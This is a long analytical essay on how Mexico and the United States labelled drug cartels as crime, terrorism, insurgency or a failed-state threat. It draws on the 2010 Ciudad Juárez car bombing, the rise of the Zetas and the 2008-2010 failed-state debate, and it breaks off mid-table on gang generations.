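# Criminal or insurgent: how governments have labelled cartels and gangs, and what followed

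## What follows from calling an armed group criminal, insurgent or terrorist

Drug cartels and street gangs have fought police, soldiers and one another in parts of Latin America and the Caribbean for decades. A government can treat such a group as a police problem, to be handled by police, prosecutors and courts, or as a security threat, a danger to the state that calls for the military, the intelligence services or emergency powers. The choice determines who takes charge, when they may shoot, how long they may hold a suspect and what they record about the group.

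Some critics argue that the police approach let cartels in Mexico and gangs in El Salvador and Haiti grow until they could challenge the state. Others blame the military approach for deaths, wrongful imprisonment and abuse that they say ordinary policing would have avoided. Both sides assume that the label caused these outcomes, which is harder to show than it seems.

The security analyst Robert Bunker wrote in *The Mexican Cartel Debate* (2011) that five fields of security studies were examining the cartels at once, each with its own assumptions, terms and preferred responses, so analysts often misunderstood one another. Only some of their terms have legal force, which adds to the confusion.

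### The terms

The United Nations convention on transnational organized crime, adopted in 2000, describes an organized criminal group as three or more people who act together over time to commit serious crimes for financial or other material benefit. Such a group uses violence as a means of making a profit.

In military doctrine, insurgency is the organized use of violence and subversion to seize, nullify or challenge political control of a region. "Nullify" is the important word for cartels, because a group can make the government powerless in a port or a neighbourhood without wanting to run the country. That possibility is the basis of John Sullivan's idea of criminal insurgency, in which criminal groups fight the state to free themselves from its control.

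States do not all agree on a definition of terrorism. National laws usually define it as violence intended to frighten the public or coerce a government, and some also require a political motive. The US statute behind the State Department's annual terrorism report, for example, covers only premeditated, politically motivated violence against noncombatants by non-state groups or secret agents. A cartel bombing without a political motive can therefore fall outside that definition even if its method resembles terrorism.

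A failed state is one that can no longer control its territory or carry out basic functions. The phrase describes a government rather than an armed group, and in practice people mostly use it to argue for outside help or intervention.

The law of war applies inside a country during a non-international armed conflict, which means sufficiently intense fighting between a state and an organized group, or between such groups.

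### The two tests for armed conflict

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 regulate armed conflict without defining it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the conventions, explains the accepted reading in *How Is the Term “Armed Conflict” Defined in International Humanitarian Law?* (2024). Some delegates in 1949 wanted the conventions to exclude banditry and internal disturbances. The working formula comes from the 1995 Tadić decision of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which refers to protracted armed violence between a government and organized armed groups, or between such groups. Lawyers have since drawn two conditions from it.

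The non-state side must be organized. Courts look for signs such as:

- a command structure, disciplinary rules and a headquarters
- control of some territory
- access to weapons, recruits and military training
- a unified strategy, and the ability to plan and supply operations
- the ability to speak with one voice and conclude agreements such as ceasefires.

The violence between the parties must also be intense. The usual indicators are:

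- the number, length and severity of the clashes
- the types of weapon, and the number and calibre of munitions fired
- the number of fighters and the kinds of forces involved
- casualties, destruction and the number of civilians in flight
- attention from the UN Security Council.

No single indicator is essential. When information about a group's command is missing, frequent and severe clashes can suggest that someone is coordinating them, but intensity cannot fully substitute for organization. There is no minimum duration, though the ICRC considers it "extremely unlikely" that a single use of force would be intense enough. Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty, adds protections in a narrower set of conflicts, where the group holds enough territory to sustain military operations against the state's forces.

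Motive is irrelevant under the law of war, so a group that fights purely for money can be a party to an armed conflict, contrary to a common argument about cartels. Classifying violence as an armed conflict does not change a group's legal status or make its cause legitimate, so it does not dignify criminals in law, as some fear, though politicians may still worry about how it looks. No central authority decides the classification, so the parties must judge for themselves which law binds them, and a government's denial does not change the facts.

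### What each label switches on

The table gives the general position. National laws differ, sometimes a great deal.

| Label | Lead agency | Lethal force | Detention | Intelligence collected | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organized crime | Police and prosecutors | Last resort, against an imminent threat to life | Arrest, charge and trial; some countries allow long detention before charge | Evidence for court: suspects, weapons, vehicles, money | Plea bargains where national law allows them; promises of impunity usually unlawful |
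| Terrorism | Counter-terrorism police and intelligence services, sometimes the army | Police rules, unless an armed conflict also exists | Often longer detention before charge, sometimes special courts | Networks, finance, travel, warnings of attacks | No general international ban; national law may restrict it, and a US terrorist listing makes material support a crime |
| Insurgency | Often the army, with police | Police rules, unless an armed conflict also exists | Ordinary law or emergency powers | Leaders, territory, supplies, popular support | Generally lawful for governments; any amnesty depends on national law |
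| Non-international armed conflict | Usually the armed forces | Soldiers may attack fighters without first trying to arrest them; civilians keep their protection | Security detention possible; humane treatment compulsory; no prisoner-of-war status | Chain of command, clashes, casualties, displacement | Lawful; the Geneva Conventions encourage special agreements |
| Failed state | Often foreign governments or the UN, beside local forces | No change from the label itself | No change from the label itself | Control of territory, public services, government capacity | No change from the label itself |

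The column on lethal force is the one most often misunderstood. A president who announces a war on a cartel and sends soldiers has changed only the lead agency. The soldiers must still follow the rules for police until the fighting meets both tests.

Intelligence gets less attention than force, but it may matter more for recognizing a threat. In July 2010 President Felipe Calderón offered other Latin American governments access to Plataforma México. Justice in Mexico, a monitoring project at the University of San Diego, described it in its *July 2010 News Report* (2010) as a national database of criminal investigations, crime data, weapons, stolen vehicles, prison inmates and police registries. Those records help an investigator find a suspect or a car, but they are a poor guide to whether a group controls a district or can sustain a campaign, which an official would need to know before changing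 the label.

### One car bomb under every label

On the evening of 15 July 2010, attackers in Ciudad Juárez, a Mexican city on the Texas border, left an injured man in a police uniform on a pavement near a Federal Police headquarters. When police and medical staff approached, someone set off a car bomb, apparently by mobile phone, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Mexico cartel kills four in car bombing* (2010). A message at the scene claimed the attack for the Juárez Cartel and threatened more. Traffickers had used bombs against rivals before, but this was their first car-bomb attack on police, according to the Associated Press in *Unprecedented car bomb attack on police by Mexican drug cartel* (2010). Officials said it was revenge for a cartel lieutenant's arrest that day, Diana Washington Valdez wrote in *FBI, ATF aid in Mexico car bomb investigation* (2010).

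Accounts differ on who died and what the explosive was. Early reports gave three deaths, but the final count was four. The Los Angeles Times listed a police officer, a doctor, the decoy (who was not a policeman) and a passing musician, while Justice in Mexico counted three police officers and a medic. The local army commander thought the explosive was "possibly C-4", a military type. A later newspaper article, reposted by the Media Awareness Project as *Concerns In Juarez Climb As Bombing Threat Grows*, identified it as Tovex, a gel that miners use instead of dynamite.

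Mexican investigators treated the bombing as organized crime. The Federal Police had replaced the army in the city three months earlier, and their officers could lawfully shoot only to protect life. The FBI sent a small team to consult, and the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives gave technical help with the device.

Mexico's National Human Rights Commission found that on 11 August the Federal Police arrested five men and beat them to make them confess to gang membership and the bombing (CNDH 2011). The men said they reached a prosecutor more than 40 hours later. The file, from the drug unit of the federal organized-crime prosecutors, listed organized crime, possession of a weapon reserved for the army, and drug offences. Police later dropped the bombing accusation, but the men stayed in jail on drugs and weapons charges, according to The World's *Mexico police tortured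 suspects Ciudad Juarez human rights body says* (2017).

The lighter label had not protected the men from torture or from 80 days in *arraigo*, a form of detention before charge that Mexican law allowed in organized-crime cases. The attorney general's office dropped the case in January 2014, after repeated medical examinations confirmed the torture, and the men went free that March, Peace Brigades International reported in *The Paso del Norte Human Rights Center calls for the reparation* (2014).

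The United States also treated the bombing as a crime. José Antonio Acosta-Hernández, who led the armed wing of the Juárez Cartel's enforcement group, La Línea, admitted directing it when he pleaded guilty in Texas, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Juarez Drug Cartel Leader Pleads Guilty to Charges Related to U.S. Consulate* (2012). He was convicted of racketeering, drug trafficking and money laundering, and of murder and weapons charges over the killing of three people connected to the US consulate. The bombing served as an example of the violence that protected his drug trade. As recently as July 2026, another defendant from the same 2011 indictment pleaded guilty to racketeering and drug conspiracy, according to the DEA's *Barrio Azteca Member Pleads Guilty Racketeering and Drug Conspiracy* (2026).

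The terrorism label would have allowed counter-terrorism investigators and intelligence services to join the police, but it would not have widened anyone's authority to shoot. The attorney general, Arturo Chávez Chávez, rejected the label the next day because, as Justice in Mexico summarized his reasoning, the cartels' motives were economic, not ideological. The U.S. Department of State's *Country Reports on Terrorism 2010* (2011) omits the bombing, which killed four people, from its list of terrorist incidents in Mexico that year. The list does include the Animal Liberation Front's propane and gasoline bombs, which damaged banks and shops in Mexico City. The difference results from defining terrorism by political motive. The department found no evidence that the criminal groups sought political or territorial control, beyond protecting and expanding their own impunity.

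Six days after the same bombing, Sullivan called the ambush "a classic insurgent attack method" in *Explosive Escalation?* (2010), though he noted that the device seemed primitive compared with those in Iraq. Military intelligence officers who shared his view would have recorded the lure, the trigger and the choice of target, and compared them with other attacks on the state. Soldiers might have led the response, but the rules on opening fire would have stayed the same.

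Those rules change only with armed conflict, and one bomb would almost certainly not have been enough to establish one, so the case has to rest on the wider fighting. Justice in Mexico cited a newspaper count of 6,262 cartel-related killings in Mexico in 2010 by 16 July, including 1,665 in Chihuahua, the state that contains Ciudad Juárez. An analyst cannot simply add up these killings, because the test concerns violence between identifiable parties. La Línea had an armed wing and was allied with a gang called Barrio Azteca against the rival Sinaloa traffickers. The ICRC would let an analyst combine the violence of allied groups that coordinate closely, but sharing an enemy is not enough. Organization looks plausible on these facts, but showing intensity would require a record of clashes, which a murder count does not provide. If both tests had been met, the army could have attacked La Línea's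 fighters on sight, La Línea would also have had duties, and the doctor's death could have been recorded as a war crime.

The bomb is weak evidence for the failed-state label, and the condition of the city matters more. Justice in Mexico estimated that tens of thousands of residents had fled since early 2008 and that around 10,000 businesses had closed since 2007. Yet the city had elected a mayor eleven days before the attack, and federal investigators could still work there. On this evidence, the government was under severe strain but still some way from ceasing to function.

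### Too late and too soon

When a government recognizes a threat too late, police face attackers they lack the equipment to stop, investigators treat connected attacks as separate murders, and the group gains time to buy weapons and bribe officials. If the government declares a threat too soon, soldiers take over work that needs evidence and arrests, and courts jail people with slight or invented ties to the group. The declaration may also give a loose gang a reason to arm and unite.

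Recognising a threat too late is easier to detect afterwards than recognising one too early. Once a group has grown powerful, its early attacks look like ignored warnings, whereas after a crackdown nobody can observe whether the gang would have faded without it. Anyone who studies only the groups that became dangerous will therefore find many cases of late recognition and few of premature recognition.

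Recognition delay is the time between good evidence that a group could challenge the state and an official response that matched it. A delay can have many causes, and it can be attributed to the label only under three conditions.

The evidence was available at the time to officials who could act on it. The bombing in Ciudad Juárez was public within hours, but Acosta-Hernández's account of his command, and of more than 1,500 murders that he directed or took part in, came only with his plea in 2012.

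Officials may set evidence aside because of corruption, fear, lack of money or a wish to calm the public. A critic who blames the label therefore needs something more specific, such as a memo that dismisses an attack because the group has no political aims, or an agency that never received the file because its mandate excluded crime. The State Department's list comes close to this. But the evidence was still discussed in Washington. In January 2011 the Congressional Research Service's *Mexico's Drug Trafficking Organizations* cited car bombs among the reasons why some observers saw terrorists or insurgents where others still saw organized crime.

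One condition is that earlier recognition would have changed the response. This is the hardest condition to establish because it requires judging what a government was able and willing to do. The Juárez bomb of July 2010 probably doesn't meet it. Calderón had launched a military-led offensive in December 2006, and the army had been in charge of security in the city until the spring of 2010. A graver label after the bombing might have changed the charges and the statistics, but the government had already used the army there.

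## Mexico, 1997 to 2010: from police matter to failed-state warnings

If labelling the cartels a police matter slowed Mexico's response, it must have done so before December 2006, when Calderón deployed the army. The Zetas are the best test of that claim. They were army deserters who worked as gunmen for the Gulf Cartel, a trafficking organization in the state of Tamaulipas, which borders the southern tip of Texas. By most accounts, they murdered a city's police chief eighteen months before Calderón took office.

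### Soldiers on the cartel's payroll

Osiel Cárdenas Guillén, who later led the cartel, began as a trafficker and an informant for the Federal Judicial Police. On 7 June 1997 the attorney general's office wrote a report that listed his arrests and described him as the man in charge of corrupting police and soldiers, according to Borderland Beat (2023), a blog about Mexican organized crime. A blog is weak evidence for such an important document, though its account fits others of that year. General Jesús Gutiérrez Rebollo, then Mexico's drug czar, had begun posting army officers to the northern states as representatives of the attorney general's office. The cartel started recruiting soldiers in early 1997, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Los Zetas* (2008), and Gutiérrez Rebollo himself went to prison for corruption. The army had a better reputation than the federal police,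 who were notorious for taking bribes, but the postings exposed soldiers to the same bribes.

In the late 1990s Cárdenas was fighting for control of the cartel and wanted bodyguards from the army's airborne special forces, known by the Spanish acronym GAFE. Lieutenant Arturo Guzmán Decenas joined him and brought roughly 30 other deserters, who came for much higher pay. Once Cárdenas had won, he put them to work collecting debts, securing smuggling routes and killing his enemies.

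Thirty desertions were easy to overlook when almost 100,000 soldiers deserted between 2000 and 2006, most in their first year. But these men had skills that ordinary gunmen lack. American, French and Israeli instructors had taught GAFE soldiers to lay ambushes, collect intelligence, detect surveillance and free prisoners. The army also had detailed information about the men who had left.

There is little evidence for the popular claim that the United States trained the Zetas. US forces gave unit training to 422 GAFE soldiers between 1996 and 1998, according to the U.S. Embassy in Mexico City's *Setting the Record Straight on Zetas and U.S. Military Training* (2009), a secret cable that later leaked. Embassy staff compared the names of nearly 5,000 Mexican soldiers who had trained with US money since 1996 against a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) list of known Zetas and found no match.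 The check could easily have missed people, since the Zetas hid their names and the embassy's older paper files had gaps. Other intelligence pointed to one retired lieutenant who had reportedly trained at Fort Bragg and whom the Zetas had forced to join.

### Nuevo Laredo under Fox

In February 2004 two Zetas freed 25 traffickers from a prison in Michoacán, on the other side of the country. The group became famous for its fight over Nuevo Laredo, a border city of 350,000 people and the main crossing for trade with the United States. The city had no police chief until Alejandro Domínguez Coello, who owned a printing shop, took the post on the morning of 8 June 2005. Within six hours gunmen had shot him dead with more than 30 bullets. Omar Pimentel, a later chief, served eight months and resigned in March 2006, hours after police found three charred bodies beside a road into the city.

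Within days of the Domínguez murder, President Vicente Fox's government sent soldiers and federal police into Nuevo Laredo under a programme called México Seguro (Safe Mexico) and took the municipal police off the streets for vetting. The army had already been pursuing the Zetas for years. Soldiers killed Guzmán Decenas in November 2002, and GAFE men who had stayed loyal helped to capture Cárdenas in March 2003. The Zetas survived these losses, and with Cárdenas in prison their new commander, Heriberto Lazcano, began to act without the cartel's permission. In 2007 an American official told a reporter that the Zetas were like a lion that now controlled its handler.

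In 2006, the last year of Fox's presidency, an attentive official would have known the Zetas as a small force with special-forces training, foreign recruits and a record of attacking the police. That September the army caught five suspected Zetas and three former Guatemalan soldiers in Michoacán with 12 assault rifles, three grenades, 3,000 rounds and ten Kevlar helmets, enough to equip a squad. Two reports of a larger arsenal came after Fox left office. In February 2008 soldiers found 89 assault rifles, more than 83,000 rounds and plastic explosives on a ranch near Reynosa. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's list of Zeta weapons, which includes ground-to-air missiles and helicopters, dates from May 2008.

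The police could only guess how small the Zetas were. As late as 2008, the Foreign Policy Research Institute put the group at 100 to 200 people. It attributed the uncertainty to petty criminals who called themselves Zetas to frighten their victims.

### Bribery as the rival explanation

Many officials may have understood what they saw and taken money to do nothing about it, whereas critics who blame the practice of labelling cartels a police matter assume that officials misread the situation.

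The evidence for bribery in Tamaulipas is strong. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that obtains declassified files, has published US embassy reporting from April 2010 that traffickers operated there with "near total impunity" alongside compromised local forces. One embassy cable mentions reports that the attorney general's office was investigating three successive governors of the state for suspected links to organized crime. Mexican governors serve six-year terms, so the suspicion went back to at least the late 1990s, when the Zetas were forming. The reported investigations did not prove the governors' guilt, but a state government under such suspicion was unlikely to press for a tougher response.

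Corruption also reached the top of the federal police. Genaro García Luna ran the federal investigative police under Fox and became Calderón's secretary of public security. In 2023 a jury in New York convicted him of helping the Sinaloa Cartel in return for bribes. His case does not readily explain the delay over the Zetas, because Sinaloa was the Gulf Cartel's main rival, which gave him a reason to go after the Zetas.

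Outsiders often could not tell whether Mexican authorities failed to act out of caution or because they had been bribed. Alonzo Peña, the deputy director of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, complained in 2010 that his agency would sometimes identify a house where a cartel figure was staying and Mexican authorities would not raid it. He thought some commanders were protecting their men after heavy losses, but in other cases "it is completely corruption," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton says Mexico drug wars starting to look like insurgency*.

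The two explanations can also work together. Treating a group as a police matter leaves it to the local police, who are usually the cheapest officials to bribe, and officials who have taken bribes have a reason to prefer the lighter label. But a graver label, which would bring in the army, might not have solved this, since the Zetas came from the army.

### Calderón's soldiers and the Mérida Initiative

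Calderón won the presidency in 2006 by less than one percentage point. Within days of taking office that December, he sent soldiers and federal police into the areas where traffickers were strongest, including his home state of Michoacán. By January 2009 the force had grown to 45,000 troops and 5,000 federal police, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Calderon seeks to dispel talk of ‘failing state’*.

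Mexico's president had few people to send other than the armed forces. The retired US general Barry McCaffrey (2009) reported in *A Growing Threat to U.S. Security* that Mexico had 390,000 police, only 26,000 of them federal. About 40 percent of all police belonged to more than 2,600 municipal forces, whose officers he described as badly trained, poorly equipped and often corrupt or intimidated. The armed forces had 225,000 members, and the public trusted them more than the police.

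Calderón used the army against the cartels without giving them a new label. He compared the Zetas to Al Qaeda, but his government still described the cartels as organized crime, and its plans make sense only on that view. The attorney general, Eduardo Medina Mora, wanted to break the four main cartels into 50 smaller groups that lacked the guns or money to resist. Calderón told reporters that by 2012 he could weaken the gangs enough for the army to withdraw and leave them to local police, according to the Associated Press' *Mexico will win drug war, leader vows* (2009). Officials measured progress in arrests, seizures and extraditions. A government can therefore escalate a long way without reclassifying its enemy, and anyone who dates recognition by the change of label will miss that escalation.

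Calderón also wanted American help. In March 2007, just before he met President George W. Bush in Mérida, he said that the United States owed Mexico "more than symbolic gestures" because American demand drove the drug trade, the Sun Journal (2007) reported. The resulting aid package, the Mérida Initiative, was worth $1.4 billion over several years, and Congress approved the first $400 million in 2008. It paid for helicopters and a surveillance aircraft for the Mexican military, as well as truck scanners, police equipment and training for police and courts. Because the package covered both military and police needs, neither government had to settle whether Mexico faced a crime wave or a war.

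McCaffrey thought the sum was trivial compared with the $700 billion that Washington had spent in Iraq and Afghanistan. He also complained that Congress had barely passed it.

### What the Joint Forces Command wrote

The failed-state dispute began with two short passages in a study of about fifty pages. The U.S. Joint Forces Command produced *The Joint Operating Environment 2008*, dated 25 November 2008, to help American officers think about wars they might fight over the next 25 years. A note at the front describes the study as "speculative in nature" and states that it does not try to predict what will happen.

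The planners first mention Mexico in a survey of Central and South America. They write that the cartels' growing assault on the Mexican government is a reminder that an unstable Mexico could become a huge homeland security problem for the United States.

The better-known passage is in a section headed "Weak and Failing States". The planners argue that most such states are chronic problems that other governments can manage over many years, but that sudden collapse usually takes everyone by surprise. Their example is Yugoslavia, which hosted the Winter Olympics in 1984 and was heading into civil war a few years later. They name Pakistan and Mexico as countries whose "rapid and sudden collapse" is worth considering as a worst case.

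The Joint Operating Environment 2008 warned that Pakistan's collapse could bring a sectarian war, a bigger haven for extremists and the loss of control over nuclear weapons. It said Mexico's collapse "may seem less likely", but that gangs and cartels were mounting a sustained attack on the country's politicians, police and courts. It predicted that the outcome of this conflict over the next several years would have a major effect on the Mexican state's stability, and that a descent into chaos would demand an American response.

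This is contingency planning, which picks cases by how much damage they would do. The planners gave no probability for Mexico's collapse and did not explain how it would happen. But the disclaimer does not cover the claim that the cartels were attacking Mexico's institutions, which was about 2008 and was accurate. The planners also listed Mexico under the heading "Weak and Failing States", so readers would predictably conclude that it was one.

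### How a scenario became a forecast

For six weeks hardly anyone noticed the study's passages on Mexico. The trade publication Inside Defense covered the study on 3 December and led with a possible worldwide military buildup, its editor later recalled in *JOE in Mexico* (Dupont 2009). The Pentagon's news service opened its story, *Joint Report Cites Potential Causes for Future Flashpoints* (Gilmore 2008), with conflicts over food, water and energy.

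The El Paso Times, published across the river from Ciudad Juárez, reported the line about collapse on 14 January 2009. Stars and Stripes, which covers the US military, repeated it the next day. The timing helped the line spread, because Barack Obama had met Calderón on 12 January and would become president on the 20th, so reporters were looking for the crises he would inherit.

As the story spread, news reports dropped the study's qualifications. In the Financial Times article *Mexico Rebuffs ‘Failed State’ Claims*, Thomson (2009) presented the line about collapse as something the study had "concluded" and cut its opening words about worst cases. The Associated Press wrote that both countries were "at risk". The Los Angeles Times reported that the command had recommended monitoring Mexico as a "weak and failing" state, which treated a section heading as a diagnosis and added a recommendation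 that appears in neither passage. The columnist Austin Bay (2009) pointed out that the study was not a prediction and accused other writers of selling fear.

Mexico's ambassador asked to see General James Mattis, who led the command. Some Pentagon websites quietly removed the study, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Future Trend Study Provokes Foreign Reaction* (2009). South Korea had complained in December that the study listed North Korea as a nuclear power. The command had announced that the listing did not reflect US policy, so the study was a poor guide to official US views of other countries.

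### McCaffrey's memo

McCaffrey, by contrast, made a forecast. He had run drug policy under President Bill Clinton, and in December 2008 he spent three days in Mexico, at García Luna's invitation, at a meeting of security specialists who advised the federal police. His listed sources were current and former officials, many from police, intelligence and diplomatic services. In a memo to the West Point military academy, he warned that within eight years the cartels "could overwhelm the institutions of the state" and gain de facto control over broad regions of northern Mexico. If lawlessness continued, he wrote, millions of refugees might cross the border.

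He rejected the idea that the cartels were a police matter, writing that Mexico was "not confronting dangerous criminality" but "fighting for survival against narco-terrorism". As evidence, he described platoon-sized groups of gunmen with night-vision equipment, anti-tank rockets, heavy machine guns and encrypted radios, and wrote that raids were turning up grenades and rifles at a wartime rate.

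Later in the memo, in a passage that both his critics and admirers tended to skip, McCaffrey wrote that the cartels "cannot defeat the government through direct violent confrontation" because the armed forces could break up any group that challenged them openly. He saw the danger in bribery and intimidation, which would persuade politicians to leave the traffickers alone. That is much closer to the military definition of insurgency, which includes nullifying political control, than to the collapse of a state. The passage also makes "fighting for survival" look like a phrase meant to get attention. McCaffrey was lobbying a new administration for a much larger aid programme.

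### Mexico City and Washington reply

Calderón's ministers wanted enough alarm in Washington to keep the aid coming, but not so much that tourists and investors stayed away. "Mexico is not a failed state," the foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, told the Financial Times and other foreign media in mid-January. Most of the violence was in six of the 32 states, she said, and 93 percent of the dead were drug dealers or members of the security forces.

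The first point was a good answer to talk of national collapse. The second is hard to believe, because nobody can know the occupation of an unidentified victim, and McCaffrey reported that 44 percent of the murder victims in the first eleven months of 2008 were unidentified. Mexican officials also disagreed about where the state was in control. Espinosa named Nuevo Laredo as one of four cities where the killings were concentrated. The same week, Mexico's consul general in Dallas listed it among the places where the government "has won", according to CounterVortex's *Mexico reacts to ominous Pentagon report*, a digest of press coverage.

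Calderón went further than Espinosa on 26 February, calling the failed-state label "absolutely false" and saying that he had not lost "any single part" of Mexican territory. He presented the killings, which the Associated Press put at 6,290 for 2008, as a sign that his campaign had put the cartels under pressure. They are weak evidence for that, because he could have claimed success just as easily if the killings had fallen.

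Independent analysts mostly agreed with him about the state as a whole. Raúl Benítez, a security scholar at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, said that the country had some failed institutions but had not failed as a state. In 2007 he had called the Zetas the most serious threat to the nation's security, and he saw no contradiction between the two views. But George Grayson, an American specialist on Mexico, thought the evidence favoured the pessimists, since the cartels were operating in more states and killing and kidnapping more people.

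The new US administration backed Mexico. On 25 March Hillary Clinton, Obama's secretary of state, said in Mexico City that she did not believe there were "any ungovernable territories in Mexico", according to the local newspaper The News (2009). The next day Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, twice told reporters that Mexico was "in no danger of becoming a failed state", as the Voice of America's *US Intelligence Chief* reported. He adopted Calderón's explanation that the violence came from the government's own offensive. Safranski (2009), in *A Mexican Standoff with Reality*, dismissed Blair's remarks as diplomatic deference to Mexico. They probably were partly diplomatic, but Blair had denied only that Mexico would become a failed state, and he was right about that.

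### Clinton says "insurgency"

Eighteen months later Clinton publicly changed her mind. On 8 September 2010, answering a question after a speech in Washington, she said that the drug-trafficking threat was sometimes turning into, or joining forces with, "what we would consider an insurgency". She said Mexico was looking more and more like Colombia 20 years earlier, when traffickers had controlled parts of that country. She wanted an equivalent of Plan Colombia, the American aid programme that had helped Colombia's army push back left-wing guerrillas. The week before, a senior official in her department had firmly denied that the drug war was an insurgency.

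The Mexican government objected within hours. Alejandro Poiré, its spokesman on security, said that Mexico was acting "in time", before the cartels could penetrate its political system, as cartels had in Colombia. Espinosa argued that Colombia's rebels had political aims and turned to crime for money, whereas Mexico's cartels had no political agenda.

Arturo Valenzuela, the State Department's senior official for Latin America, qualified Clinton's remark the same day, according to *Mexico not a Colombia-style insurgency* (Begg, 2010). He said she had not meant a militarized group trying to take over the state for political reasons. But of car bombs that could hurt innocent people, Colombia Reports quoted him as saying, "you can define them as terrorist acts." The department later left the Juárez car bomb off its list of terrorist incidents for that year.

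Obama himself rejected the comparison with Colombia in an interview that the Spanish-language newspaper La Opinión published on 9 September. He said Mexico was a vibrant democracy with a growing economy, and so could not be compared with the Colombia of 20 years before. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama rejects Clinton comment on Mexico* also noted a widespread view inside the US government that fighting the cartels required the tough methods of Plan Colombia, whatever officials called the cartels in public.

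Clinton and Espinosa disagreed partly because they were comparing Mexico with different conflicts in Colombia. Clinton had spoken of traffickers and of 20 years ago, which suggests she meant Pablo Escobar and the cartels of about 1990. Espinosa responded to a comparison with the guerrillas, an interpretation Clinton had invited by mentioning Plan Colombia.

Thomas McNamara, the US ambassador to Colombia from 1989 to 1991, rejected Obama's argument in the Los Angeles Times' *Why Hillary Clinton was right about Colombia and Mexico*. He wrote that Colombia in Escobar's time was also a large democracy with a vibrant economy. He agreed that drug lords had a very limited political agenda and let the government run schools, collect taxes and hold elections. But they demanded that officials obey them in matters affecting their business, and they killed those who refused. McNamara called this a usurpation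 of sovereign power and therefore an insurgency, and he contrasted it with the American mafia, which never tried to replace the government's authority.

The two sides agreed on most of the facts, but Espinosa and Valenzuela thought an insurgent has to want political power, and McNamara did not. The military definition supports McNamara, since nullifying the state's control is enough to meet it. Sullivan and other academics had been making a fuller version of his argument for years.

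Mexico also had a practical reason to resist the word "insurgency", since the label might bring in American soldiers. In February 2011 the US Army's under secretary, Joseph Westphal, called the drug war an insurgency, suggested that the United States might have to send troops, and then apologized, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mexico drug war an insurgency* (2011).

### What became of the warnings

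Mexico did not collapse. In April 2009, a month after Blair's statement, swine flu broke out there, and a commentator at the Council on Foreign Relations (2009) thought Mexico's handling of it should end the talk of a failed state. In an October 2010 letter published in USA Today, *Despite organized crime, Mexico is no failed state*, Mexico's ambassador boasted that investors had just oversubscribed a hundred-year Mexican government bond. The millions of refugees never came, and Calderón handed over power on schedule after the 2012 election, well inside McCaffrey's eight years.

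All of this evidence concerns the national government. Bondholders care whether the treasury in Mexico City will pay them, and they can expect it to do so even while gunmen control a highway in Tamaulipas.

McCaffrey was closer to the truth about that highway. In August 2010, about two weeks before Clinton spoke, gunmen believed to be Zetas murdered 72 migrants near San Fernando. The two lead investigators disappeared the day after the bodies were discovered and were later found dead. The next year searchers in the area found graves with the remains of hundreds more people, according to the National Security Archive. The US embassy had warned in April 2010 that Mexico's government had failed to foresee the Zetas' offensive and was not ready for it. Marines had arrested seven suspects in the migrant massacre by early September, so the state could still carry out operations in Tamaulipas, but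 it could not protect travellers or its own investigators there. Calderón's claim that he had not lost any part of the country was true only in the sense that nobody else had formally claimed to govern any of it.

McCaffrey's warning about control of "broad regions of northern Mexico" is harder to judge because he never said how much territory he meant or what would count as control. By 2010 cartels controlled parts of Tamaulipas by any reasonable standard, but not the north as a whole. The Joint Forces Command made no forecast to judge.

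Calderón had sent out the army two years before either document appeared, and Congress had approved the first Mérida money before the command finished its study. This timing weakens the argument that the warnings prevented a collapse by frightening governments into action. Whether the soldiers made matters better or worse is disputed.

### Did the police label cause a delay before 2006?

Blaming the label for the delay requires, first, that officials had good evidence at the time, so the length of the delay depends on the starting date. The attorney general's office apparently knew in 1997 that Cárdenas was buying police and soldiers, but neither his bribes nor the 30 deserters who guarded him were yet a challenge to the state. The prison raid of February 2004 is a better starting point. The murder of Domínguez in June 2005 is better still, because within two days the political scientist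 Jorge Chabat told the Los Angeles Times that the killers were "openly defying the Mexican state". If a matching response began with Calderón's deployment, the delay was between eighteen months and just under three years. That was a long time for people in Nuevo Laredo, but far less than the nine years counted from 1997. If Fox's deployment of troops in June 2005 counts as a matching response, there is almost no delay to explain.

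It is also not clear that the label held officials back. It is hard to find an official of the Fox years who dismissed the Zetas because they had no political aims. Espinosa and Valenzuela did make that argument about the cartels, but in 2010, when tens of thousands of soldiers were already deployed. For the earlier period, the evidence points to bribed police, a compromised state government and, in places, fear.

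The weakest part of the claim is that earlier recognition would have changed the response. Fox's army had killed the Zetas' founder and caught their employer without giving the group a graver label, and the group became more independent as a result. Stopping the supply of trained men might have helped. In 2006 the defence ministry asked Congress for prison terms of up to 60 years for deserters who joined cartels. Calderón proposed a 60-year sentence again in April 2009, and that August the bill was still waiting for Congress to reconvene. Mexico could have adopted longer sentences for deserters in 1997 without calling anyone an insurgent, because they are an ordinary criminal penalty.

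## The argument over criminal insurgency, 1993 to 2015

Scholars had described insurgents who fight for profit before most people had heard of the Zetas. Officials watching Nuevo Laredo in 2005 could therefore have used the concept, though they may have had good reasons not to. Security specialists argued for two decades about whether the concept made sense, and the argument grew angrier after Clinton used the word "insurgency" in 2010.

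### Metz's commercial insurgency

Steven Metz, a political scientist at the US Army War College, asked what would replace the communist guerrilla wars for which the army had written most of its doctrine. In *The Future of Insurgency* (1993), he defined insurgency as low-level, protracted violence meant to overthrow a political system or force a fundamental change in the political and economic order. He expected two new forms. "Spiritual" insurgents would seek meaning and justice. "Commercial" insurgents would mainly want wealth, because they had come to believe, through Western popular culture, that money brings power and personal meaning.

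Metz offered this as speculation, and commercial insurgency fits his own definition badly, because someone getting rich under a political system often prefers to keep it. The problem is clearer in *Counterinsurgency* (Metz 1995), where he wrote that Cold War insurgents had to strip the regime of legitimacy and seize that legitimacy for themselves. A trafficker who bribes a police chief takes away some of the regime's legitimacy but may have no interest in claiming it. Most later objections to criminal insurgency start from this difference.

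### Three generations of gangs

Sullivan came to the subject from street policing in the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department. In a 1997 article he proposed that gangs can develop through three generations as they become more political, more international and more sophisticated. He restated these markers in *From Drug Wars to Criminal Insurgency* (2012).

| Generation | Main concern | Reach | Leadership | Politics |
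|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turf | Protecting a few blocks, loyalty to the gang, opportunistic crime | A neighbourhood | Loose | Very limited |
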